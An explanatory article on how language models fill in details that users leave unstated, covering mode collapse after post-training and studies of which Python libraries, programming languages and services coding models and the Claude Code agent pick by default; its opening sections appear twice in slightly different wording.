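# What language models assume when users leave details unstated

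## What a default is and how a language model comes to have one

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People use these models to produce software, letters, stories and reports from short instructions, which almost never specify every detail of the result. Suppose a developer types "add user authentication" into a coding agent, a language model system that edits files, installs packages and runs commands as well as answering in text. The developer wants people to be able to log in, but hasn't said whether they should use a password, an existing Google or GitHub account, or an emailed link. The instruction also doesn't specify whether the login code lives in the project or comes from an outside company that charges per user, how long a login lasts, whether new users must confirm an address, which pages stay public, or what the login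 page looks like. The working code that the agent returns will settle all of these details. A model's default is the value it most often supplies for a detail the user left unstated.

A request is underspecified when several materially different results would satisfy it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines an underspecified prompt as one that omits essential requirements, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". A requirement here is a single checkable condition on the result. In the paper's running example, a developer gives a travel adviser instructions about tone and scope but none about warning of bad weather or mentioning visas. The word "essential" suits developers, whose instructions have to serve many later conversations. It is too strict for a one-off request, because nobody can say beforehand which details a given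 user will care about.

A sentence can also be underspecified without being ambiguous. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) gives the example "Don't spend too much", which has only one reading but omits what the listener should not spend. Similarly, the request "Add user authentication" has a clear meaning, but a model that understands it perfectly still has many details to decide.

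Users leave details unstated for different reasons. One developer does not care how long a login lasts. Another cares a good deal that customer data stays on the company's own servers, but forgot to say so or thought it obvious. A third has never heard of emailed login links and so could not have asked for one. The request reads the same in each case, and all three reasons can apply to different details of one developer's request. Yang and colleagues allow that developers sometimes do not care, but think it at least as likely that developers overlook the gap until it causes trouble in use. This is a judgement about engineering practice, as they did not measure how often each happens.

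### An average over what the user left out

Let x stand for everything the model receives, y for its answer and z for one unstated detail, such as the login method. The probability of any particular answer is then

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the probability that the model uses login method z given the input x. The second is the probability of that exact answer given the input and the method. Multiplying the two and summing over all methods gives the answer's total probability. Suppose the model's probabilities are 60 percent for passwords, 30 percent for an outside account and 10 percent for emailed links. Each answer settles on one method, often at an early line that loads a particular library, and the rest of the answer has to fit that choice. The 60/30/10 split appears only across many answers. The default is the z with the largest p(z | x), which here is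 passwords.

The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any model and does not imply that the model lists the options and weighs them. The share of developers who get passwords also depends on how the surrounding software picks each next word. If it draws words in proportion to their probability, about 60 developers in 100 get passwords. If it always takes the most likely word, that number can approach 100 even though the model is the same.

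Four things shape p(z | x). Training text and post-training determine the function p, while the system prompt and the files already in the project are part of x. Post-training follows a model's first pass over large text collections, and in it developers use examples and ratings to make the model a useful assistant. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's words. If a project already contains a login library, the share for that library may be close to 1, which is appropriate because the developer chose it earlier, even though the request doesn't mention it. In an empty project, the choice depends on habits from training. Yang and colleagues found that defaults can also change with the wording of a prompt and with a new version of the same model, so a default is specific to a model version and a setting.

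A language model can acquire defaults from its training text alone. Of the models Wildenburg and colleagues tested, only one had been instruction-tuned. When the researchers put underspecified sentences in ordinary contexts, the models treated them much like their fully specified counterparts and showed little sign of uncertainty between the possible readings.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is how far a model's answers to the same open request cluster on one value. It is measured by sending the request many times and finding the share of answers that contain the most common value. If three values have shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the concentration is 0.60. An estimate from only 100 answers is rough, and a true share of 60 percent will commonly come out anywhere between 50 and 70 percent.

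The share of the most common option doesn't show how the rest is spread, so some researchers prefer an effective number of options. One version is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. In the example, that is 1 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about 2.2 effective options out of three. Another measure is the total variation distance from an even split, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each share and one third. Here it is about 0.27, the fraction of probability that would have to move to make the options equally likely.

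All of these depend on what counts as the same answer. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety in wording and in meaning separately. On a story-writing task, one line of models rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in variety of wording over post-training but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in variety of meaning. Someone who only counted distinct phrases would conclude that the stories had become more varied, even though a reader of several would find them more alike.

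Models with strong defaults may still differ in what those defaults are. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100 and got 42 from OpenAI's GPT-4o in 78 percent of calls. The most common answers from five other model families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Ruling out a default tends to bring up the next one. When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o gave 37 in 52 percent of calls.

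### How post-training can sharpen a mild preference

Base models, meaning models before post-training, usually spread their probability more evenly across possible answers. Asking for a random number is a clean test of this because nothing in the request favours any answer. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, tested 15 base models and their tuned versions, computing the probability of every integer directly instead of counting replies. All 15 moved further from an even spread after tuning. For a number from 1 to 30, the distance from an even spread in one of Google's small Gemma models rose from 0.135 before tuning to 0.966 after, with practically all of the probability on 17.

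Open questions follow the same pattern. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) found that the largest group of similar answers made up a median 38 percent of a small base model's output and 97 percent of its tuned version's. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared ten answers from each model to each of 200 questions. All ten fell into one group on 1 percent of the questions for the base model and 28.5 percent for the tuned model. Some of this loss of variety is welcome, because base models make more mistakes and wrong answers are varied. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. They found that 83 percent of the drop remained on an instruction-following test and 38 percent on a set of short programming problems.

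Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation that starts with the people who rate answers. Familiar text is easy to read, and psychologists have long found that people like and trust what they process easily. Raters with that taste will reward an answer for being typical as well as for being good. The paper writes the reward for answer y as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

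Here r_true is the answer's actual merit, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, which stands in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the raters' taste. (The paper's formula has a further term that depends only on the request and cancels out.) Preference training then looks for a model π that earns a high average reward without straying far from the base model. A penalty of strength β enforces the second part. The best solution has a known form, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r / β), and putting the reward into it gives

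π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

When several answers have equal merit, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the base model's distribution raised to a power above 1.

If α equals β in the login example, the power is 2. Squaring the shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each by that total gives about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and the effective number of options falls from 2.2 to 1.5. With a power of 3, the shares become 89, 11 and less than 1 percent. The mild lean toward passwords in the training text has become a strong one because raters liked what looked normal, although no one judged passwords better than emailed links.

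There is decent evidence that raters prefer typical answers. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings, in which both answers had the same score for correctness. The answer that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher helpfulness score. Moving from one standard deviation below the average gap in probability to one above it raised an answer's chance of getting the higher score by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other collections, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. One of those collections consists of GPT-4's judgements, so the preference is not purely human. Answers with equal correctness scores can still differ in clarity and relevance, so some of the apparent preference for typical answers may be a preference for good writing.

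That taste leads to a sharpened default only if the answers are equal or nearly equal in merit and training gets close to the theoretical optimum. Two less obvious assumptions matter more for the login example.

One problem is that the estimate of α, 0.57 to 0.65, uses average probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. The difference is small for one-word answers. For 200-token answers with β at 0.1, the per-token version gives a power of about 1.03, while putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives 6.7. The ratings are therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

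The other is that the power applies to complete answers, and each login method covers many possible answers. Suppose the 60 percent for passwords is spread evenly over 100 different programs, while outside accounts and emailed links have ten programs each. Squaring every program's probability and adding up the results by method leaves passwords with 26 percent and outside accounts with 66. Outside accounts become the default because their probability is spread over fewer programs. The split of 78, 20 and 2 percent holds only if the answers within each method are equally varied.

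A bigger difficulty for the account is timing. Post-training commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and raters' preferences come in only afterwards. Yet in the authors' own test on poems, variety fell from 45.4 percent in the base model to 20.8 after fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference training. About 70 percent of the loss came before any preference data. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish every stage, and found two different histories:

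| Olmo 3 line | Change at fine-tuning | Change at preference training | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The researchers point to the training examples. Those for the Think line came from only two other models, and a model that imitates two others may well pick up their habits. The comparison is not perfectly clean, since the Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model. But Jang and colleagues also found the narrowing in a Mistral model whose makers describe no preference stage. Extra training in itself does not seem to be responsible, because a Qwen model with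 trillions of additional tokens of ordinary training sampled about as well as its base, while the instruction-tuned version did far worse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Liu, in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training removed it. The narrowing evidently depends on the training recipe, and a preference for typical text can be at most part of the cause.

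GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, instead attribute the narrowing to the training objective. They argue that the objective in common use has a narrow distribution as its optimum, whichever algorithm is used to optimize it. The formula above shows how this could happen without any preference for familiar answers. If α is zero, β is 0.1 and passwords earn a reward just 0.1 higher than the alternatives, their odds go up by a factor of e, about 2.7. The shares become 80, 15 and 5 percent, with almost the same top share as squaring produced. The small difference in reward could come from a quirk in the ratings, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the models that score answers during training do pick up such quirks from their data. Narrowing can also occur without rewards. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode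 Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), small models became too concentrated in some conditions merely from fitting a limited sample of an artificial language. A measured concentration of 0.8 is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

Tuning may do more than sharpen. Sharpening raises the probability of each single answer to a power, which never changes their order, so the most likely answer stays the most likely. Ansari found that base models gave multiples of ten about as often as chance would predict, while tuned models almost never did, and concluded that tuning creates the habit of avoiding them. I would discount that conclusion a little, if only because any model that nearly always answers 17 will seldom answer 20.

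## What a default is and how a language model comes to have one

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People use these models to produce software, letters, stories and reports from short instructions, which almost never specify every detail of the result. Suppose a developer types "add user authentication" into a coding agent, a language model system that edits files, installs packages and runs commands as well as answering in text. The instruction doesn't specify whether people log in with a password, an existing Google or GitHub account, or an emailed link. It also doesn't specify whether the login code is part of the project or comes from an outside company that charges per user, how long a login lasts, whether new users must confirm an email address, which pages stay public, or what the login page looks like. The agent will return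 working code that settles all of these details. A model's default is the value it most often supplies for a detail the user left unstated.

A request is underspecified when several materially different results would satisfy it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines an underspecified prompt as one that omits essential requirements, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". A requirement here is a single checkable condition on the result. The paper's running example is a travel adviser whose developer wrote instructions about tone and scope but none about warning of bad weather or mentioning visas. The word "essential" suits developers' instructions, which have to serve many later conversations, but it is too strict for a one-off request, because nobody can say beforehand which details a given user will care about.

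Underspecification is also broader than ambiguity. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, give the example "Don't spend too much", which has only one reading but omits what the listener should not spend. "Add user authentication" is similarly clear, but a model that interprets it perfectly still has many details to decide.

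Developers leave details unstated for different reasons. One may not care how long a login lasts. Another may care a good deal that customer data stays on the company's own servers, but forget to say so or think it obvious. A third may never have heard of emailed login links, so could not ask for one. The request reads the same in each case, and one developer may omit different details for different reasons. Yang and colleagues accept that developers sometimes do not care, but think they are at least as likely to overlook the gap until it causes trouble in use. This is a judgement about engineering practice rather than a measurement.

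### An average over what the user left out

Let x stand for everything the model receives, y for its answer and z for one unstated detail, such as the login method. The probability of any particular answer is then

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the probability that the model chooses login method z given its input x. The second is the probability of that exact answer given that method. Multiplying the two and adding the products over all methods gives the total probability of the answer. Suppose the probabilities are 60 percent for passwords, 30 percent for an outside account and 10 percent for emailed links. Each answer still uses one method, often fixed by an early line that loads a particular library, and the rest of the answer has to fit it, so the 60/30/10 split appears only across many answers. The default is the z with the largest p(z | x), which here is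 passwords.

The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any model and does not imply that the model lists the options and weighs them. The share of developers who get passwords also depends on how the surrounding software picks each next word. It is about 60 in 100 if the software draws words in proportion to their probability, but can rise towards 100 if the software always picks the most likely word, even though the model is unchanged.

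Four things shape p(z | x). Training text and post-training determine the function p. In post-training, developers use examples and ratings to turn a model already trained on large text collections into a useful assistant. The other two, the system prompt (standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's words) and the files already in the project, are part of x. If a project already contains a login library, the share for that library may be close to 1. This is appropriate because the developer had already chosen the library, even though the request did not mention it. In an empty project, the model has no such earlier choice to follow and relies on habits from training. Yang and colleagues found that defaults can also shift with the wording of a prompt and with a new version of the same model, so a default belongs to a particular version in a particular setting.

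Training text alone is enough to produce defaults. Only one of the models that Wildenburg and colleagues tested had been instruction-tuned. When the researchers gave the models underspecified sentences without pointing out the missing detail, the models treated them much like their fully specified counterparts and showed little sign of uncertainty between the possible readings.

### Measuring concentration

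Concentration measures how far a model's answers to the same open request cluster on one value. It is the share of answers that contain the most common value when the request is sent many times. If three values appear in 60, 30 and 10 percent of the answers, the concentration is 0.60. With only 100 answers, a true share of 60 percent will commonly come out anywhere between 50 and 70 percent.

The share of the most common option does not show how the rest is divided, so some researchers prefer an effective number of options. One version is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. In the example, that is 1 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about 2.2 effective options out of three. Another measure is the total variation distance from an even split, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each share and one third. Here it is 0.27, the fraction of probability that would have to move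 to make the options equally likely.

All of these depend on what counts as the same answer. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) scored wording and meaning separately. On a story-writing task, one line of models rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in variety of wording over post-training but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in variety of meaning. A count of distinct phrases would have shown the stories becoming more varied, while someone who read several of them would have found them less varied.

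Models can have different defaults even when each one gives a single answer much more often than any other. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 percent of calls, while the most common answers from five other model families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. When the researchers told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it switched to another default, giving 37 in 52 percent of calls.

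### How post-training can sharpen a mild preference

Base models, which have not yet had post-training, usually spread their probability across more answers than tuned models do. Asking for a random number is a good test of this because there is no reason to favour any answer. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the probability of every integer directly, instead of counting replies, for 15 base models and their tuned versions. All 15 moved further from an even spread after tuning. When one of Google's small Gemma models was asked for a number from 1 to 30, its distance from an even spread rose from 0.135 before tuning to 0.966 after, with practically all of its probability on 17.

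Open questions follow the same pattern. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), the largest group of similar answers made up a median of 38 percent of a small base model's output and 97 percent of its tuned version's. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a base model's ten answers to a question all fell into one group for 1 percent of 200 questions, compared with 28.5 percent for the tuned model. Some of this loss of variety is welcome, because base models get more things wrong and wrong answers are varied. To separate out that effect, Karouzos and colleagues recounted using only correct answers. They found that 83 percent of the drop in variety remained on an instruction-following test and 38 percent on a set of short programming problems.

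Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation that starts with the people who rate answers. Familiar text is easy to read, and psychologists have long found that people like and trust what they process easily. Raters with that taste will reward an answer for being typical as well as for being good. The paper writes the reward for answer y as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

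Here r_true is the answer's actual merit, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, which stands in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the raters' taste. (A further term in the paper's formula depends only on the request and cancels out.) Preference training then looks for a model π that earns a high average reward without straying far from the base model. A penalty of strength β enforces the second part. The best solution has a known form, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r / β), and putting the reward into it gives

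π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

When several answers have equal merit, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the base model's distribution raised to a power above 1.

If α equals β in the login example, the power is 2. Squaring the shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each by that total gives about 78, 20 and 2 percent. The effective number of options falls from 2.2 to 1.5. With a power of 3, the shares become 89, 11 and less than 1 percent. In this example, a mild lean toward passwords in the training text becomes a strong one because raters liked what looked normal, even though nobody judged passwords better than emailed links.

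There is decent evidence that raters prefer typical answers. Zhang and colleagues examined 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings, in which both answers had the same score for correctness. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score. When an answer's probability advantage over its rival rose from one standard deviation below the mean to one above it, its chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other collections, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. One of those collections consists of GPT-4's judgements, so the preference is not limited to human raters. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity and relevance, so some of the apparent preference for typical answers may be a preference for better-written ones.

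Deriving a sharpened default from that taste also requires assuming that the answers are equal or nearly equal in merit and that training gets close to the theoretical optimum. The paper's estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, are based on average probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. The difference is small for one-word answers. But if all the answers are 200 tokens long and β is 0.1, the per-token version gives a power of about 1.03, while putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives 6.7. The ratings are therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

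The 78, 20 and 2 percent in the worked example hold only if the login methods are equally varied inside. The power applies to complete answers, and many different programs can use the same login method. Suppose the 60 percent for passwords is spread over 100 equally likely programs, while outside accounts and emailed links have ten each. Squaring every program's probability and adding up by method gives passwords 26 percent of the total and outside accounts 66. Outside accounts become the default because their probability is spread over fewer programs.

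Timing is the bigger difficulty for the account. Post-training commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and raters' preferences come in only afterwards. Yet in the test that Zhang and colleagues ran on poems, variety fell from 45.4 percent in the base model to 20.8 after fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference training. About 70 percent of the loss came before the preference stage. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish every stage, and found that the loss came at different points in different lines:

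| Olmo 3 line | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The researchers point to the Think line's training examples, which came from only two other models, and a model that imitates two others may well pick up their habits. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model. But Jang and colleagues also found the narrowing in a Mistral model whose public description includes fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning from ratings. Extra training in itself does not seem to be responsible, because a Qwen model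 with trillions of additional tokens of ordinary training sampled about as well as its base, while the instruction-tuned version did far worse. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training removed it. The training recipe evidently matters, and a preference for typical text can be at most part of the cause.

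GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, instead locate the cause in the training objective. They argue that under common settings the objective's optimum is already a narrow distribution, whatever algorithm is used. The formula above shows how this could happen without a preference for the familiar. If α is zero, β is 0.1 and passwords earn a reward just 0.1 higher than the alternatives, their odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. The shares become 80, 15 and 5 percent, with almost the same top share as squaring produced. The small difference in reward could come from a quirk in the ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studies the models that score answers during training and traces biases of this sort to those models' data. Narrowing can also arise without rewards. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and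 Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), small models became too concentrated in some conditions just from fitting a limited sample of an artificial language. A measured concentration of 0.8 is therefore not enough to identify which of these causes is responsible.

Tuning may also do more than sharpen the distribution of answers. Sharpening raises each answer's probability to a power, which never changes their order, so the most likely answer stays the most likely. Ansari found that base models gave multiples of ten about as often as chance would predict, while tuned models almost never did, and concluded that tuning creates this avoidance. The finding is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because any model that nearly always replies 17 will seldom reply 20.

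Whatever the cause of a narrow default, the model can still have information about the alternatives. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and got A in all 200 calls. When they asked it in a single call to describe the same distribution, it gave 70 and 30.

### Judging whether the outcome was the user's choice

A strong default is not enough to show that a model decided something for a user. That also depends on whether the outcome would have been different without the default, whether the user was aware of it, and whether the user endorses it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

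Counterfactual effect is how much the outcome would have differed had the model supplied another value or asked. Suppose 80 percent of developers ship password login when the agent supplies it, and 30 percent still end up with passwords when the agent supplies emailed links, because they go back and change the code. The default's effect is then 50 percentage points. On the simplest reading, 30 developers in 100 get passwords whatever the agent does, 20 never do, and 50 keep what they receive. Concentration gives no information about that split, because an agent can supply passwords every time and still have no effect if all the developers would have insisted on them anyway.

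Awareness is whether the user knew that a choice was made for them. It can be partial, as when a developer sees the name of a login library scroll past without realising that there were others. Endorsement is whether the user would keep the supplied value after seeing the alternatives. A developer may be happy with a choice they never noticed, or may notice one they dislike and be too busy to change it. A large counterfactual effect does little harm to a developer who does not care about the detail and would readily endorse the supplied value, but it could be serious for one who forgot to mention where customer data must stay.

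Different kinds of study measure different aspects of defaults. A prompt test sends a model many requests with one detail left out and counts what it supplies. This measures well what the default is and how often the model chooses it, but no users are involved, so it cannot show which choices they would have kept. Experiments that randomly assign people to models with different defaults can directly measure how a default changes the result, and researchers can ask the participants what they noticed. Recorded sessions show who supplied a detail and whether the user objected, though a user who didn't object may have approved, not cared or not looked. Published code and text can show whether a model's habits appear widely in finished work, provided researchers can separate them from trends already under way, but they contain almost no evidence of what any author knew.

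Endorsement is the hardest to observe, because someone has to show the user the alternatives. Trials that ask users first, or show them the options, come closest, but the order of the options and any "recommended" label can sway the answer. A developer who sees the alternatives only after the login page works may keep it because it already works, rather than because they prefer passwords.

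## Software tests: the libraries, languages and services models pick

Code is easy to score in a prompt test because a Python program names every library (package of ready-made code) it loads, and researchers can count the names. They can also count programming languages and, with more judgement, the outside services that a coding agent connects to a project. It is harder to tell whether the most common choice is a habit or the right answer.

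### Libraries in Python programs

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and open models from Meta (Llama 3.2), Mistral, Alibaba (Qwen2.5-Coder) and DeepSeek. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so they are several generations behind the models of 2026. The first test used BigCodeBench, a public collection of 1,140 Python tasks with reference solutions. The researchers dropped every task whose description named a library used in its reference solution, which left 525 tasks. Each model wrote three programs per task.

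The prompt also told the model to "choose, import and use at least one external library". One of the tasks asks for lists of random integers and the mean of each list. Python's built-in modules can do this, but the model had to use an external library, and NumPy, the usual package for numerical work, is an obvious candidate. The researchers tried other wordings on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder. Making the external library optional, or not mentioning it, hardly changed how often the popular libraries appeared, so the instruction does not explain the pattern, at least for these two models. Use of the popular libraries fell clearly only when the prompt asked for the standard library "unless strictly necessary", and the external libraries that remained came from the same small group.

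NumPy, pandas (for tables of data) and Matplotlib (for charts) were the top three libraries for every model. The paper gives two figures for unneeded NumPy, which use different denominators. The first, "up to 45%" of cases, is a share of the tasks on which a model loaded NumPy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet loaded it on 340 tasks, and the reference solution did not use it on 152 of those (45 percent). Across the eight models, this share runs from 35 to 45 percent. The second figure is 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution does not use NumPy (63 percent).

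Individual models loaded NumPy on between 25 percent (DeepSeek, 76 tasks) and 54 percent (Claude 3.5 Haiku, 165 tasks) of the 305 tasks. No single model reaches 192, so that figure presumably counts the tasks on which at least one of the eight loaded NumPy. The range for individual models is more relevant to someone who uses only one, though it is a little high for a single request, because a task counts if any of its three programs loaded NumPy. The reference solution is one acceptable program among many, so departing from it is not an error, and the comparison does not show that NumPy made the other programs worse.

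Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries over the whole set. That is about what the tasks call for, since the reference solutions use only 34, but the models use the same three libraries unusually often. Twist and colleagues see a lack of diversity in the range itself, which they contrast with the more than 7,000 Python libraries that had passed 100,000 downloads in July 2025.

A second test used prompts closer to what a developer might type. The researchers asked for the initial code of a database project, a neural network, a distributed computing project (one that spreads work over many computers), a web scraper and a web server. They collected 100 responses per project from each model, and this time they did not require an external library. Every model used SQLAlchemy in at least 99 of its 100 database projects, and all 800 scrapers used both Beautiful Soup and Requests.

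On other tasks, the models' habits were equally firm but differed from model to model. For the neural network, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used PyTorch every time, while the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models used TensorFlow every time. Pooled percentages hide these differences. For example, Ray, a library for distributed computing, has a 16 percent share across the eight models, but 100 of its 126 appearances come from Qwen2.5-Coder, which never used anything else.

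Twist and colleagues conclude that models prefer established libraries to rising ones. Flask, a web framework from 2010, appeared in 88 percent of the web servers and FastAPI, from 2018, in 9 percent, although FastAPI was gaining stars on the code-sharing site GitHub much faster. On the benchmark tasks, pandas appeared in 58 percent and its newer rival Polars in none. The researchers acknowledge that stars are an imperfect measure of momentum. They also counted stars up to December 2024, but GPT-3.5-turbo's knowledge cutoff is September 2021 and DeepSeek's is May 2023, so later growth could not have influenced those models' choices. The models did not always prefer the older library. In distributed computing, they preferred Dask to Celery, which is six years older.

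### Programming languages, and the gap between advice and code

The same team then left the programming language open. The models used Python for 90 to 97 percent of the short problems in six collections. On one of these, AixBench, which comes from comments in Java programs, the two Claude models used Java more often than Python, while the other six models still used Python more often. Python had the most contributors of any language on GitHub only in 2024, so an even sample of public code should produce a more mixed result. The researchers suspect that model makers favour Python when they assemble training data or during post-training.

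Python suits most short problems, so its dominance there proves little. For a harder test, Twist and colleagues wrote five project descriptions for which they consider Python a poor choice: a web server that handles many simultaneous requests, a cross-platform application with a graphical interface, a low-latency trading platform, a library for running tasks in parallel, and a command-line tool for system-level programming. Each model again wrote each project 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, which the paper reports as 58 percent. That figure is a share of combinations, not of programs. No response used Rust, a language designed for speed and safe use of memory.

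The preference for Python varied by project. Python was the most common choice for seven of the eight models on the trading platform and on the parallel library, but for only two on the web server, where five models mostly wrote JavaScript. The prompts asked for "initial code", and a quick Python prototype can be a sensible first step even if the finished system needs another language.

One result also failed to replicate when the researchers reran the projects on two models at several temperature settings, which control how freely a model picks less likely words. In the main test, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the parallel library in C++ all 100 times. In the rerun, it used Python in 56 to 69 percent of responses at every temperature.

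To find out whether the models would defend these choices, the researchers asked each one to list the best libraries or languages for the same projects, in order. They compared that ranking with the ranking by actual use, using Kendall's τ_b:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

N is the number of pairs of options, C the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs that tie in each ranking. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones −1. For libraries, 9 of the 40 combinations had a statistically significant value:

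| Project | Significant values of τ_b |
|---|---|
| Database | none |
| Neural network | 0.57 (GPT-3.5-turbo) |
| Distributed computing | 0.41 (GPT-4o-mini), 0.60 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 0.60 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Web scraper | 0.42 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 0.49 (GPT-4o-mini), 0.55 (Qwen2.5-Coder), 0.60 (DeepSeek), 0.73 (Mistral) |
| Web server | none |

For languages, none of the 40 was significant.

The correlations for libraries understate how consistent the models were. All eight models recommended SQLAlchemy first for the database project and then used it nearly every time, yet none has a significant correlation. When a model uses only one library, all the others tie for last place, which leaves almost no ranking to correlate. For the web server, seven of the eight models most often used the framework they had ranked first.

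The mismatch for languages is much more convincing because it shows up in the models' first choices. A model's top recommendation was its most-used language in only 7 of 40 combinations. For the trading platform, seven models recommended C++ first and the eighth recommended Rust. But seven of the eight then wrote mostly Python, and the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote mostly Java.

Asking the models to think about the choice of language first removed much of the gap between what they recommended and what they used. The researchers added one of three instructions to the project prompts for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder: think step by step about the language, double-check the choice, or list the best languages before starting. Without these instructions, the top recommendation was the most-used language in 3 of the 10 combinations of model and project. With them, it was the most-used in 23 of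 30. When GPT-4o-mini had to list the best languages first, it switched from always using Python for the trading platform to always using C++. The model can produce the information that favours C++, but a plain request for code does not prompt it to do so. Jang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o could describe a distribution it failed to sample from.

### A coding agent at work in a project

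In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) ran a similar test on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They wrote 100 requests, with five wordings for each of 20 categories, and named no tools. Some requests asked for advice ("i need a database, what should i use") and others gave an order ("add user authentication"). The agent worked in four small starter projects: a web application built with the JavaScript framework Next.js, a Python data service, a browser-based invoicing application built with the React library, and a command-line tool. Not every category applied to every project, so there were 270 pairings of request and project. Each of three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) handled every pairing three times, for a total of 2,430 runs.

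Separate Claude Code agents then read the answers and extracted the main tool from each. They identified a main tool in 2,073 runs, and the published shares leave out the other 357. In 136 of those, Claude Code had asked the developer a clarifying question, and in another 68 it had asked for permission to proceed. Leaving out all 357 makes the defaults look stronger. GitHub Actions, a service that tests and publishes code automatically, accounts for 94 percent of classified answers in its category (152 of 162) but 84 percent of all runs in that category (152 of 180). The payment service Stripe falls from 91 percent (64 of 70) to 71 percent (64 of 90) when all runs are counted.

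| Category | Most common choice | Share of classified answers | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions | 94% | 84% |
| Payments | Stripe | 91% | 71% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui | 90% | 71% |
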